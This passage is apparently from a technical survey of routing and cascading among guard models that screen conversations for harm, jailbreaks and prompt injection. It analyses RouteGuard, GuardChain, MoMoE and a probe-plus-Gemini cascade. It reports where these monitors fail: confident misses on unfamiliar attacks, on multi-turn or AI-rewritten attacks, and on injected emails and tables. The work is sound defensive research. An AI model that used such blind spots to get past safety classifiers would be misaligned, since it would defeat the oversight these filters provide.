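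Setting the threshold from costs requires accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that can ask a human for help. The model should escalate when its probability of being wrong is above the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. If an error costs five times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 0.2. A model that underestimates its chance of being wrong by 0.1 will then fail to escalate cases where the true chance is between 0.2 and 0.3.

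Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every escalation, which makes sense if the next model is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a senior model that makes mistakes. After finishing its work, the junior model should escalate if its probability of being right is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is the senior model's probability of being right, γ is the penalty for escalating and *L* is the penalty for an error. With γ/*L* at 0.10, the threshold is 0.85 when *q* is 0.95 and 0.60 when *q* is 0.70. If the senior model is a specialist, *q* may differ greatly from one message to the next.

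### When the first model's confidence is enough

Most cascades escalate when the first model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the rule that such cascades approximate. It is best to escalate input *x* when

$$P(\text{model 2 is right} \mid x) - P(\text{model 1 is right} \mid x) > c$$

where *c* is the cost of running the second model. Confidence estimates only the second of these probabilities. It is sufficient when ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This happens, for example, if the second model has the same chance of error on every input.

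A specialist violates this condition. Suppose the filter can escalate only one of two messages, A or B. On message A, the first model has a 60% chance of being right and the specialist has a 95% chance. On message B, the first model has a 50% chance and the specialist has a 30% chance. A rule based on confidence escalates B, which lowers the chance of a correct verdict on that message by 20 percentage points. Escalating A would have raised the chance of a correct verdict on A by 35 points.

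Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with two image classifiers. The first was trained on all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second was trained on all the dog photographs and a varying share of the others. When that share was 100%, routing by both models' confidence worked only slightly better than routing by the first model's alone. At 4% and 2%, when the second model was a dog specialist, the gain was large, because routing by the first model's confidence alone sent the specialist many photographs that were not of dogs.

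Using the second model's confidence means running that model every time, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. A small network trained to predict the second model's advantage from the first model's full list of class probabilities avoided this problem. It beat the confidence rule in the specialist setting, especially when few images could be escalated. The confidence rule uses only the largest probability, but the others can help show whether the image looks like a dog. The first model had already computed these probabilities, so keeping them added almost no overhead.

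Learned rules can fail too. When the second model had seen 8% of the other photographs, its advantage was harder to predict, and one of the learned rules fitted its training data but failed on new images. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reports a similar failure for that type of rule in one medical-image test, and very poor results for the confidence rule in another. A learned rule can also become outdated when the second model's reliability changes over time, a case that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) analyzes.

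Confidence rules can also perform poorly for reasons other than specialization. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of some classes, so that neither model could do well on them. The confidence rule kept escalating images from those classes, which used up the budget without improving accuracy. It also did worse than a learned rule when some classes were rare in training but common in testing, because the larger model handled the rare classes better. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a cascade in which escalation lowered accuracy at every rate tested for one type of error. That cascade starts with its strongest judge and passes on that judge's least confident cases.

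Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, quantifies the value of a confidence score. For two models, the gain in accuracy over escalating at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

$$\Gamma_1 - \Gamma_2, \qquad \Gamma_i = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\left(\text{AUROC}_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where π*ᵢ* is model *i*'s accuracy and AUROC*ᵢ* measures how well the first model's score separates model *i*'s right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time and the second 90%, and the score has an AUROC of 0.8 for the first model's answers. If it has no relation to the second model's errors, the average gain is 6.3 percentage points. If it predicts those errors equally well, the gain is only 3.6 points, because the cascade then escalates many inputs that the second model also gets wrong.

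Bouchard also tested cascades of language models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades beat the best single model within the budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing more models did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the scores were accurate and reflected only the current model's errors. The benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty common to all the models.

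The simple rule can still work well on familiar data. Berestizshevsky and Even (2018), in *Sacrificing Accuracy for Reduced Computation*, found an almost linear relation between confidence and accuracy in their image classifiers. On photographs of house numbers, stopping early when confidence was high more than halved the computation and reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

### What it costs to recover the missing score

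In the 0.515 example, the router had already computed B's weight of 0.45, and hard routing discarded it. Hard routing never produced B's score of 0.9, because B did not run. Keeping the router's probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but getting B's score requires running a second model. A fair comparison has to count that run as part of soft routing's computation, since the builder could have used the same computation for a stronger specialist A.

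The router's probabilities can also show when the extra run is unnecessary. Let *w* be the router's probability for A, *a* be A's score and *t* the threshold. B's score is at most 1, so if A's score is below the threshold, B can change the verdict only if

$$wa + (1-w) > t$$

In the example, the left side is 0.11 + 0.45 = 0.56, so B should run. If the router had given A 0.70, the left side would be 0.44, and the filter could skip B without changing the verdict. If A's score is above the threshold, B can change the verdict only if *wa* falls below *t*. Checking these conditions gives the same verdicts as full soft routing with fewer model runs.

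### When hard routing loses little

The same inequality shows why a nearly certain router can usually discard its probabilities. With *w* at 0.99 and a threshold of 0.5, B can overturn a pass only if A's score was above about 0.495. Low thresholds require the router to be more certain. A builder who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm should flag anything above 0.05. At that threshold, if the router is 90% sure, B can still change the verdict even when A's score is 0.

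Training can push a router towards this kind of certainty. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) analyzes mixture-of-experts models in which one expert is clearly best for most tokens. In these models, a soft mixture can nearly match the best expert's performance only if the router gives that expert nearly all the weight. Soft and hard routing then give almost the same result.

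Hard routing is also harmless when the specialists are interchangeable. If A and B would give a message the same score, the weights don't affect the weighted score. For cascades, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong decision about escalation increases expected loss by the difference between the two models' chances of error, adjusted for the penalty for running the second model. However, the specialists have to agree on the messages that are hard to route, which equal recall on a benchmark doesn't guarantee.

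A later stage can repair a routing error if it rereads the whole message and can send it to another specialist. A stage that reviews only flagged messages can't repair the error in the 0.515 example, because A allowed that message. Rereading every message removes this gap but gives up much of the saving from routing.

Even a stage that rereads the message may benefit from earlier estimates. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) derives a strategy that combines quality estimates made before a model runs with estimates made from its output. This strategy improves on an ordinary threshold cascade when the earlier estimates are informative, and reduces to one when they are not.

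### Errors that the router does not report

Soft routing helped in the 0.515 example because the router's probabilities reflected its uncertainty. If the router had instead given A 0.98 and B 0.02, with the same specialist scores, the weighted score would have been 0.214, and the message would have passed under either hard or soft routing.

If a well-calibrated router gives 1,000 messages a probability of 0.98 each, it is wrong on about 20 of them, and the weighted sum accounts for those errors. If it is wrong on 120, its probabilities don't reflect the other 100 errors. *EpiArb* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that any rule that uses only a model's output scores must treat two inputs with the same scores alike. If one is harmful and the other harmless, no way of weighting the scores or passing them on can tell the inputs apart.

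A model can be accurate even if its confidence doesn't predict its errors. In *System Switch* (2026), fast models chose commands in a game and passed their least confident choices to a slower model. For the two most accurate models that weren't trained on the task, this worked no better than passing on choices at random. A less accurate model benefited much more because its confidence predicted its errors.

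Detecting an error that the scores don't reveal requires other evidence. Zhang and colleagues get it from components inside the model that compare each possible answer with the text before the model combines the results into a final score. They measure how far these components disagree with the final answer. In a simulation, the ordinary confidence score was better at choosing cases to escalate when there were no confident errors, but the disagreement measure was better once such errors made up 5% of cases.

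The real test had fewer confident errors than the simulation might suggest. The model got 68 of 481 questions wrong, and its confidence was above the median in only three of those errors. The internal components favored the right answer in 21 of the 68 errors and contradicted only 3 of the 413 correct answers. With 20% of questions escalated, a cascade using this signal was 2.5 points more accurate than one using confidence alone. The signal was strongest on security-policy questions, where the components favored the right answer in 15 of 23 errors, often because the surrounding text had outweighed a short decisive clause. On arithmetic questions, they favored the right answer in only 5 of 32 errors.

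## Experiments with specialist guard models behind a router

Some of the RouteGuard experiments by Mo and colleagues keep the specialists fixed and change only the router, so they come close to measuring how much bad routing lowers performance. With the same five specialists, one measure of accuracy ranges from 48.55 to 70.99 out of 100 depending on the router. The best single guard model, without routing, scores 70.54.

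### The benchmark and the specialists

Mo and colleagues tested RouteGuard on GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations that they compiled from nine existing datasets. About half are unsafe. Three language models from different companies labelled each conversation as safe or with one or more of 15 harm categories. The models agreed completely on 20,133 conversations, and human annotators decided the labels for the other 12,327.

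Each specialist is a copy of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained further on one domain. Agent safety and non-violent misconduct have one category each, cybersecurity has three, social risks four and physical harm five. These total 14 because the paper's list of domains omits one category, terrorism and organized crime. The omission may be a mistake, but if no specialist covers that category, even a perfect router can't send those conversations to a suitable model.

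The specialists learn to output "none" for harms outside their domains, so a misrouted harmful conversation usually gets the same output as a harmless one.

### Same specialists, different routers

RouteGuard's router is another Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Mo and colleagues also put four conventional routers in front of the same specialists. The weakest was a nearest-neighbour router, which finds the most similar training conversations and combines their domain labels.

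The main measure is F1, which combines missed violations and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of correct flags, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses. Category macro F1 is the average of each category's F1 score, computed only on unsafe conversations. Unsafe F1 measures how well the filter separated harmful conversations from harmless ones, regardless of category.

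| System | Category macro F1 | Unsafe F1 | Safe/unsafe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, nearest-neighbour router | 48.55 | 71.45 | 71.33% |
| Specialists, small neural-network router | 57.84 | 80.39 | 78.45% |
| RouteGuard, 0.6B router | 67.76 | 88.67 | 86.28% |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 70.99 | 91.48 | 89.19% |
| Single Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 62.65 | 89.81 | 87.41% |
| Single Qwen3Guard-8B | 70.54 | 91.26 | 88.99% |

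The specialists are identical in the first four rows, so the differences between those rows come entirely from which specialists ran. The last two columns also show what kind of error a weak router causes. If *A* is the accuracy, the share of all conversations that are harmful and correctly flagged is

$$\frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

RouteGuard's 8B router leads to an estimated 580 correct flags per 1,000 test conversations, compared with about 359 for the nearest-neighbour router. With the weaker router, the system misses about 220 more harmful conversations per 1,000 tested and raises about 40 fewer false alarms. Specialists trained to output "none" outside their domains would produce this pattern, but so would a router that sends too many harmful conversations past all the specialists. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

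The advantage over the best single model is much smaller, at 0.45 points of macro F1. Mo and colleagues call their gains over single models "modest but consistent" and give no margin of error. Macro F1 also counts every category equally, so rare categories can affect it heavily. Only 70 conversations in the whole benchmark have child abuse as their sole violation, compared with 2,259 for hate speech and harassment.

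The best version of RouteGuard does not save computation either. Its 8B router reads every conversation before any specialist runs, so it uses at least as much computation as the single 8B model. The router also does much of the detection, since any conversation it sends to no specialist is classified as safe. With 0.6B models throughout, routing raises macro F1 by 5 points over the single model but lowers safe/unsafe accuracy by 1 point. A filter that only has to block or allow would therefore gain little from RouteGuard on familiar data.

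### Conversations from unfamiliar sources

Mo and colleagues kept two of the nine datasets, with 6,663 conversations, out of training. On these, category macro F1 fell to about 30 for RouteGuard and 19 for the single Qwen3Guard-8B. Unsafe F1 was 66.33 for RouteGuard with the 8B router and 36.94 for the single model. By the same formula, RouteGuard caught about 127 harmful conversations per 1,000 and the single model 54. Routing thus made a large difference within the Qwen3Guard family.

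Other single models did better. Llama Guard 3 8B had an unsafe F1 of 66.11, almost the same as RouteGuard's. Per 1,000 conversations, it caught about 149 harmful ones, some 21 more than RouteGuard, but raised about 45 more false alarms. ShieldGemma-9B caught about 154, so RouteGuard's recall was at most 83%. A builder who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would prefer either of these models to RouteGuard. Comparing all the systems at the same false positive rate would be fairer, but RouteGuard as built combines lists of categories, not scores, so it has no threshold to adjust.

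RouteGuard was still better at identifying the type of harm. Its category micro F1, which pools the counts from all categories, was 53.00, compared with 46.38 for Llama Guard 3. This difference matters if the filter treats a conversation about self-harm differently from one about a cyberattack.

### Which domains benefit

Specialization helped much more in some domains than in others. This table gives macro F1 within each domain:

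| Domain | 0.6B specialist | Single 0.6B model | Single 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 82.80 |
| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 | 74.23 |

The agent-safety specialist outscores a single model more than ten times its size by 11 points. For social risks, which include hate speech and misinformation, the single 8B model outscores the specialist by 3.6 points and an 8B specialist by 2.4. A general model with one added specialist for agent safety, which Mo and colleagues did not test, might therefore provide most of the benefit with a much simpler routing decision.

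The RouteGuard paper tests how well the system takes on new domains by adding the five domains one at a time. Single models retrained on each new domain in turn became worse at identifying categories, while RouteGuard, with its older specialists frozen, held up better. But its router update used a 20% sample from all domains, old and new, an advantage that the single models apparently lacked.

### The missing oracle test

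The paper and its appendices do not report how often the router chose the correct set of domains, or how well the specialists would do under oracle routing. It is therefore unclear how much of RouteGuard's remaining error a better router could remove. Oracle routing would be straightforward to test, because GuardZoo's labels give the correct set of domains for every conversation.

In the table of domains, the specialists average about 78.8 when weighted by the number of categories in each domain, nearly 8 points above RouteGuard's overall score. The single 8B model has about the same gap without a router, averaging about 78.5 in the same table and scoring 70.54 overall. The gap therefore probably reflects how the domain scores were computed rather than routing errors.

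Testing specialists apart from the router can completely hide routing errors. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) tested a system in which one model looks for damaged crops and a second diagnoses the damage. It first evaluated the second model on all the truly damaged crops, regardless of how they were routed, and found no difference between oracle routing and the real router. When it then ran the two models together, the first sent 526 healthy samples, 55.1% of all the healthy ones, to the second, which gave every one a false diagnosis because it has no output for a healthy plant. RouteGuard's specialists fail in the opposite direction because they can output "none".

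Misrouting can also be nearly harmless. *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) describes a router that chooses a task-specific version of an image classifier for each image. Oracle routing improved results by only 0.3% to 0.6%, and in one configuration 56.4% of misrouted images still received the right label. For example, the router sent 32 photographs of house numbers to the version for handwritten digits, which has the same ten possible answers, and it classified 27 of them correctly. RouteGuard's specialists have no categories in common, so the wrong specialist could not output the correct category even if it detected the harm.

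### Specialists that vote

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, studied routing among specialists that all predict whether moderators removed a given Reddit comment. They trained seven specialists, each on comments from one subreddit (a Reddit community), and another five, each on one type of rule violation. The router, a small classifier, identified the right subreddit for 78% of test comments and the right type of violation for 62%.

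The system runs the *K* specialists with the highest router probabilities, and each outputs "remove" or "keep". It can combine these outputs in two ways. The first adds up the router probabilities of the specialists that chose "remove" and removes the comment if the sum exceeds 0.5. This is only partly soft routing, because it keeps the router's probabilities but reduces each specialist's answer to one bit. The second is a majority vote, which uses the probabilities only to choose the *K* specialists.

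For the subreddit specialists, the majority vote was consistently better than the weighted sum, because the router's probabilities were too concentrated for the sum to make much use of several specialists. A specialist with a weight above 0.5 decides the outcome alone, which happened in 72.7% of cases on unfamiliar subreddits. Goyal and colleagues also tried weights based on how similar a comment was to each specialist's training data. These weights were much more even and raised the F1 of the weighted sum by 4 to 5 points. Keeping a router's probabilities therefore helps little if they are almost as extreme as a hard decision.

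On 30 subreddits that had no specialist of their own, the best version reached a micro F1 of 72, compared with 65.6 for the best single model that Goyal and colleagues trained on the same kind of data. The clearest gains came from running five or all seven of the subreddit specialists. When all seven vote, the router does not affect the result, so much of the gain probably comes from combining several models. Combining them also takes up to seven model runs per comment instead of one.

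Adding more violation specialists did not help. Goyal and colleagues suggest this is because one violation is enough to justify removal. In a majority vote, four specialists that correctly find nothing in their own areas can outvote the one that finds a violation. RouteGuard avoids this by treating a flag from any chosen specialist as sufficient.

Results on the seven familiar subreddits come closer to an oracle test, because each subreddit has a model trained on its own comments. With specialists built on the language model Mistral, always using that model gives an average F1 of 76.0, while the routed system, which is not given the subreddit, averages 73.6. With Llama, the figures are 68.8 and 67.7. These losses are small for a router that is wrong about a fifth of the time, perhaps because many subreddits share rules. The largest loss, about 5 points, was on r/changemyview, a debating forum.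 However, the comparison mixes the effects of misrouting and of combining specialists, and there are no separate results for misrouted comments.

A system can also combine the specialists' scores. *MOMAT* (2026) describes a classifier for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It typically has three to five small expert networks that each produce a raw score, and it adds these scores using weights from a separate gating network. Training adjusts the experts and the weights together to make the final sum accurate, so the individual scores do not have to be calibrated. RouteGuard's specialists are trained separately, so the accuracy of a sum of their scores would depend on how well each one is calibrated.

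### Calibration on unfamiliar material

A guard model's calibration can vary greatly from one dataset to another. Liu and colleagues measured it for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error on user prompts, 0.144, but its error ranged from 0.044 to 0.338 across datasets. On a set of jailbreak prompts, its verdicts were mostly right (an F1 of 92.8), but its probabilities were far off (a calibration error of 0.349). Most of the models gave the majority of their predictions a confidence above 90%.

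Newer models have the same problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guard models on seven datasets that they had kept out of their own model's training. The error of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the starting point for RouteGuard's specialists, ranged from 0.033 to 0.344. It was highest on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Their own model compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, and it had the lowest average error, 0.088. Even so, its error ranged from 0.019 to 0.160. (The evaluation method matters too. WildGuard's error on OpenAI's moderation dataset was 0.338 in the earlier study and 0.206 in this one.)

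A correction fitted on one dataset helps only a little on others. Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. They fitted the constant on one small set of prompts and applied it to four datasets of model responses. The average calibration error fell for eight of the nine models, but by at most 0.033. It rose from 0.114 to 0.145 for the ninth, which had been the best calibrated.

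On new data, the ranking of scores seems to hold up better than the probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard model's verdict is right and tested them on 13 held-out datasets. The models still ranked verdicts well by reliability, but their lowest calibration error was 0.206. Such scores are therefore better suited to choosing what to escalate than to use in a weighted sum.

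A threshold can fail more badly than these averages suggest. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied three detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an AI system will read. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then applied it unchanged to other material, including emails and tables with attacks inserted. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Where there were enough misses to measure, the missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or less.

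The usual check, calibration error over all documents, would not have revealed this. One detector had an error of 0.062 on a set of emails and tables, some harmless and some containing scams or misinformation, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 documents were attacks, so even completely confident misses could add at most 60/838, or about 0.07, to the overall error.

If a specialist gives a misrouted attack a score of 0.01, passing that score to a later filter does not help it catch the attack. The filter would need a score from a different model.

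These calibration studies don't isolate the effect of misrouting, because they change the dataset, which can alter the topic, format and labelling rules at once, and none has a router that sends inputs to the wrong specialist. Mo and colleagues don't measure calibration on misrouted inputs either. A researcher could do so by running every specialist on every test conversation, recording its scores, and comparing its calibration and recall on the conversations the router sent to it correctly with those on the conversations the router sent to it by mistake.

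### Training specialists on misrouted inputs

A builder can prepare the specialists for the router's mistakes instead of improving the router. Bicici, Keskin and Akarun (2018) tried this with a tree-shaped image classifier in *Conditional Information Gain Networks*. At each fork, a router gives each branch a probability, and the branches become specialists in different groups of images. During training, an image goes down every branch whose probability is at least ρ. For the first 25 passes through the data, ρ was 0, so every branch learned from every image. It then rose to 0.4, after which only about 2% of images went down both branches of a fork. After training, each image follows only the most probable branch.

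The network averaged 92.36% accuracy on photographs of clothing, compared with 92.27% for an ordinary network with almost four times as many parameters. On handwritten digits, the figures were 99.36% and 99.25%. These results show that the whole design works, but Bicici and colleagues did not train a version without the early exposure to all images, so the benefit of that step is unknown.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) tests a related idea in the expert layers inside a language model, using a training method meant to make the experts more equal in quality. The test forced misrouting by replacing the router's top-ranked experts with middle-ranked ones. Prediction error rose with both the new method and ordinary training, but the increase was 4.3% smaller with the new method. The gain is modest, but the test isolates the response to bad routing. Yoon and colleagues,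 by contrast, left the experts unchanged and retrained the router.

The closest evidence for guard models comes from another RouteGuard experiment. Mo and colleagues trained five overlapping specialists on all 15 categories, varying only the random seed, so that any of them could judge any conversation. They then trained a router to pick the combination that best matched the true labels. With a 0.6B router and two specialists per conversation, this system slightly beat RouteGuard on macro F1. With a 4B router, RouteGuard's score rose from 67.76 to 70.24, while the overlapping system gained little. Broadly trained specialists therefore seem safer when the router is weak, but they benefit less from a strong one.

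Training RouteGuard's specialists to flag harmful conversations from other domains would make misrouting less dangerous, but it could blur the boundaries that the "none" rule is meant to keep clear. A possible compromise is to add a separate output for "harmful, but outside this domain", which could trigger a second routing attempt.

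## Experiments with cheap guard models that escalate to stronger ones

A cascade saves computation by not sending its stronger model the inputs that its first model classifies confidently. Its accuracy therefore depends on how often the first model is confident but wrong. In GuardChain, a cascade for detecting jailbreaks, the first model confidently cleared more than half of the attacks from unfamiliar sources. Two other cascades made fewer errors than their stronger model did alone, because the first model was right about some inputs that the stronger one got wrong.

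### How GuardChain escalates

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardChain, a cascade designed to avoid running a neural network on an expensive graphics processor for every request. The first stage is a filter that checks for fixed text patterns common in attacks. The second is LightGBM, a classifier made of many small decision trees, which works mainly from how often words and short strings of characters occur in the prompt. Both run on ordinary processors. The last stage is Mamba-130M, a small language model that runs on a graphics processor.

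Each stage scores a prompt from 0 to 1 and escalates it if the score falls within a set distance of 0.5. Otherwise it blocks prompts with higher scores and allows those with lower ones. The default distance is 0.15, so LightGBM allows prompts that score below 0.35, blocks those above 0.65 and sends the rest to Mamba. Mamba receives the prompt without LightGBM's score.

Majhi and colleagues tested GuardChain under three conditions. For the familiar condition, they mixed prompts from nine public datasets and split them at random into training and test sets. For the unfamiliar condition, they trained LightGBM on four of the datasets and tested it on the other five. For the altered condition, they used a program to disguise the text of the familiar prompts. The table gives F1 scores.

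| Test prompts | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | Filter and LightGBM | All three stages | Share reaching Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.968 | 0.960 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 1.9% |
| Altered | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 3.8% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.412 | 0.981 | 0.435 | 0.573 | 20.3% |

The full cascade scores below the better of its two models in every row. It also takes 33 to 43 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 24 for Mamba alone, because LightGBM is slower than Mamba. The cascade does save money, since ordinary processors are cheaper to rent. Majhi and colleagues estimate that on unfamiliar prompts it costs $3.58 per million requests, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone.

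### Confident misses on unfamiliar attacks

LightGBM gives almost no weight to words missing from its training data. An attack that uses new vocabulary therefore tends to get a low score and not reach Mamba, which handles inputs with scores near 0.5.

Majhi and colleagues' counts imply that LightGBM confidently cleared between about 1,830 and 1,910 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks (57% to 60%) without escalating them. The paper reports 2,307 (72.2%), but that is the number of attacks that get through when there is no third stage and LightGBM has to decide every prompt that the filter leaves. Adding Mamba as the third stage reduces the misses by 397, to 1,910 (59.8%), so LightGBM must have escalated at least 397 of the 2,307. A few of the remaining 1,910 may also have reached Mamba and got past it, but probably no more than about 80, since that is how many attacks Mamba alone misses in the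 whole test set.

The cascade's recall on these attacks is 40%. A perfect third stage could have raised it to at most about 43%, because the other attacks never reached that stage.

The F1 scores in the unfamiliar condition can mislead because 97% of the prompts are attacks. A filter that flagged everything would score 0.985, slightly more than Mamba. There are only 100 harmless prompts, of which Mamba wrongly flags 42 and the cascade flags 7. Mamba catches far more attacks (97.5%), but few services could accept a false positive rate of 42%. Comparing the two at the same false positive rate would be fairer and probably narrow the gap.

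Mamba may also have been trained on the five datasets that were unfamiliar to LightGBM. Majhi and colleagues used the same trained copy of Mamba in all three conditions, and its training data appear to include the mixed set, which contains prompts from all nine sources. Such training could make a large difference. Gemma-2B, a larger language model they also tested, scored 0.795 on the unfamiliar prompts after training on four sources and 0.997 after training on the mixed set. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Mamba generalizes better than LightGBM. It is much stronger evidence of a problem with escalation, because the cascade sent only a fifth of the prompts to a model that could recognize nearly all of these attacks.

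### Wider margins and a learned router

A wider margin sends more prompts to Mamba. On unfamiliar prompts, widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573, which corresponds to recall rising from roughly 31% to 40%. On familiar and altered prompts, F1 changed by at most 0.002.

Majhi and colleagues tested margins up to 0.35 only on altered text. The LightGBM model in that test did far worse than the one in the table, apparently because it had trained only on unaltered prompts. As the margin grew from 0.05 to 0.35, the share of prompts it escalated rose from 3.6% to 34.4%, and F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.65. At the widest margin, LightGBM could clear a prompt only if it scored the prompt below 0.15. Recall was still only about 49%, although Mamba alone catches 94% of altered attacks, so LightGBM must have scored a large share of the attacks below 0.15. Widening the margin enough to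 catch them would send most of the traffic to Mamba.

They also replaced the fixed margin with a learned router. It uses LightGBM's score and five simple properties of the prompt, such as its length and how often it repeats words, to estimate whether the prompt should be sent to Mamba. On familiar prompts without the pattern filter, the router reached an F1 of 0.980 while escalating 1.1% of prompts. In the same test, LightGBM alone scored 0.970 and a fixed margin of 0.10 scored 0.971, so the router found useful escalations that the margin missed.

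That gain is suspiciously large, however. The router makes about 60 fewer errors than LightGBM alone but escalates only about 65 prompts, so almost every escalation would have had to correct an error. The router's score of 0.993 on unfamiliar prompts is weak evidence of how well it would handle new attacks, because the LightGBM model in this test already scored 0.991 on them alone. That model had probably trained on prompts from the same sources.

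On altered text, the router scored 0.31, worse than the fixed margin's 0.39, and escalated only 0.4% of prompts. Majhi and colleagues suggest that the router had learned from familiar prompts to rely on LightGBM's confident scores, and continued to do so when those scores were wrong. The router had LightGBM's exact score but had not learned in training when that score was unreliable.

### A first stage that later stages cannot correct

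On familiar prompts, LightGBM scores 0.968 alone and 0.909 with the pattern filter in front of it. The filter makes the final decision on 18% of these prompts, so they never reach LightGBM. Adding Mamba at the end raises the score only to 0.911, because those prompts don't reach Mamba either.

Majhi and colleagues do not report whether the extra errors are misses or false alarms. If the filter only blocks prompts, which would fit its list of attack patterns, the extra errors must be false alarms. The drop in F1 would then require at least 400 more false alarms among the 2,756 harmless prompts, raising the false positive rate from 2.5% to about 17% or more. The filter probably caused this drop, because F1 fell by only 0.006 on altered text, where the filter decided about 4.5% of prompts.

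An easy fix for this problem would be to send prompts that match a pattern on to LightGBM, with a note of which pattern matched, so that LightGBM could override a bad match. This would be slower, because LightGBM would have to process the 18% of familiar prompts that it now skips.

### When a cascade beats its stronger model

A cascade and its stronger model reach the same verdict on every escalated input, provided that the stronger model has the final say. Any difference in their errors comes from the inputs that the cheap model keeps:

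$$E_{\text{cascade}} - E_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{i \in \text{kept}} \left(e_i^{\text{cheap}} - e_i^{\text{strong}}\right)$$

Here *E* is the total number of errors, and *e* is 1 if the model is wrong about input *i* and 0 if it is right. The cascade does better than the stronger model only if the cheap model makes fewer errors on the inputs it keeps than the stronger model would make on them. The models therefore need complementary errors, meaning that the cheap model is right about some inputs the stronger one gets wrong, and the cheap model has to keep the right inputs. GuardChain's models do have complementary errors on familiar prompts, where only 23% of the mistakes made by Mamba and a simpler relative of LightGBM overlap. This did not help with the unfamiliar attacks that LightGBM kept.

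Kramár and colleagues had more success with a probe in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. (Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also begins with a probe.) When Flash judged about 8% of inputs, the cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). A cascade could have a lower error than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every input. They also report that the cascade misses a smaller share of attacks than Flash while calling it less than 10% of the time, but the results they plot to support this are for weighted error, which also counts false alarms.

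The probe and Flash have different weaknesses:

| Test inputs | Error | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by another AI model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Short harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
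| Short ordinary requests | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Their method for setting the two thresholds makes direct use of these differences. It sorts the validation inputs by probe score and starts from a policy that sends all of them to Flash. It then calculates how the total loss would change if the probe cleared the *k* lowest-scoring inputs itself:

$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\ell_i^{\text{clear}} - \ell_i^{\text{Flash}}\right)$$

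The first term is the loss from clearing input *i*, and the second is the loss from Flash's verdict on it. A similar sum, *R*(*k*), covers the *k* highest-scoring inputs, which the probe would flag. The choices at the two ends do not affect each other, so the method can add the sums and repeatedly take whichever step adds the least loss per call to Flash saved. *L* falls whenever the probe correctly clears an input that Flash would have flagged, so handing work to the cheaper model can reduce errors as well as cost. For the same reason, sending Flash more than the optimal number of inputs increased the error.

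The evidence that the cascade beats Flash is not very strong. The error bars overlap at most of the settings Kramár and colleagues compared, and they identified the best setting using results on the test data. They also do not report the cascade's results for each kind of attack, so it is unclear how many of the rewritten attacks that the probe misses reach Flash. The evidence that the cascade roughly matches Flash at a small fraction of the cost is much stronger.

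The Gemini probe also has an advantage over LightGBM because it reads the activations of a large language model, which reflect the meaning of a request, while LightGBM works mostly from surface features of the text. But a simple linear probe, which also reads activations, missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, compared with 3% for the probe in the cascade. If the linear probe gave those missed attacks low scores, a cascade built on it would have cleared them without sending them to Flash, much as GuardChain did with unfamiliar attacks.

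### What complementary errors are worth

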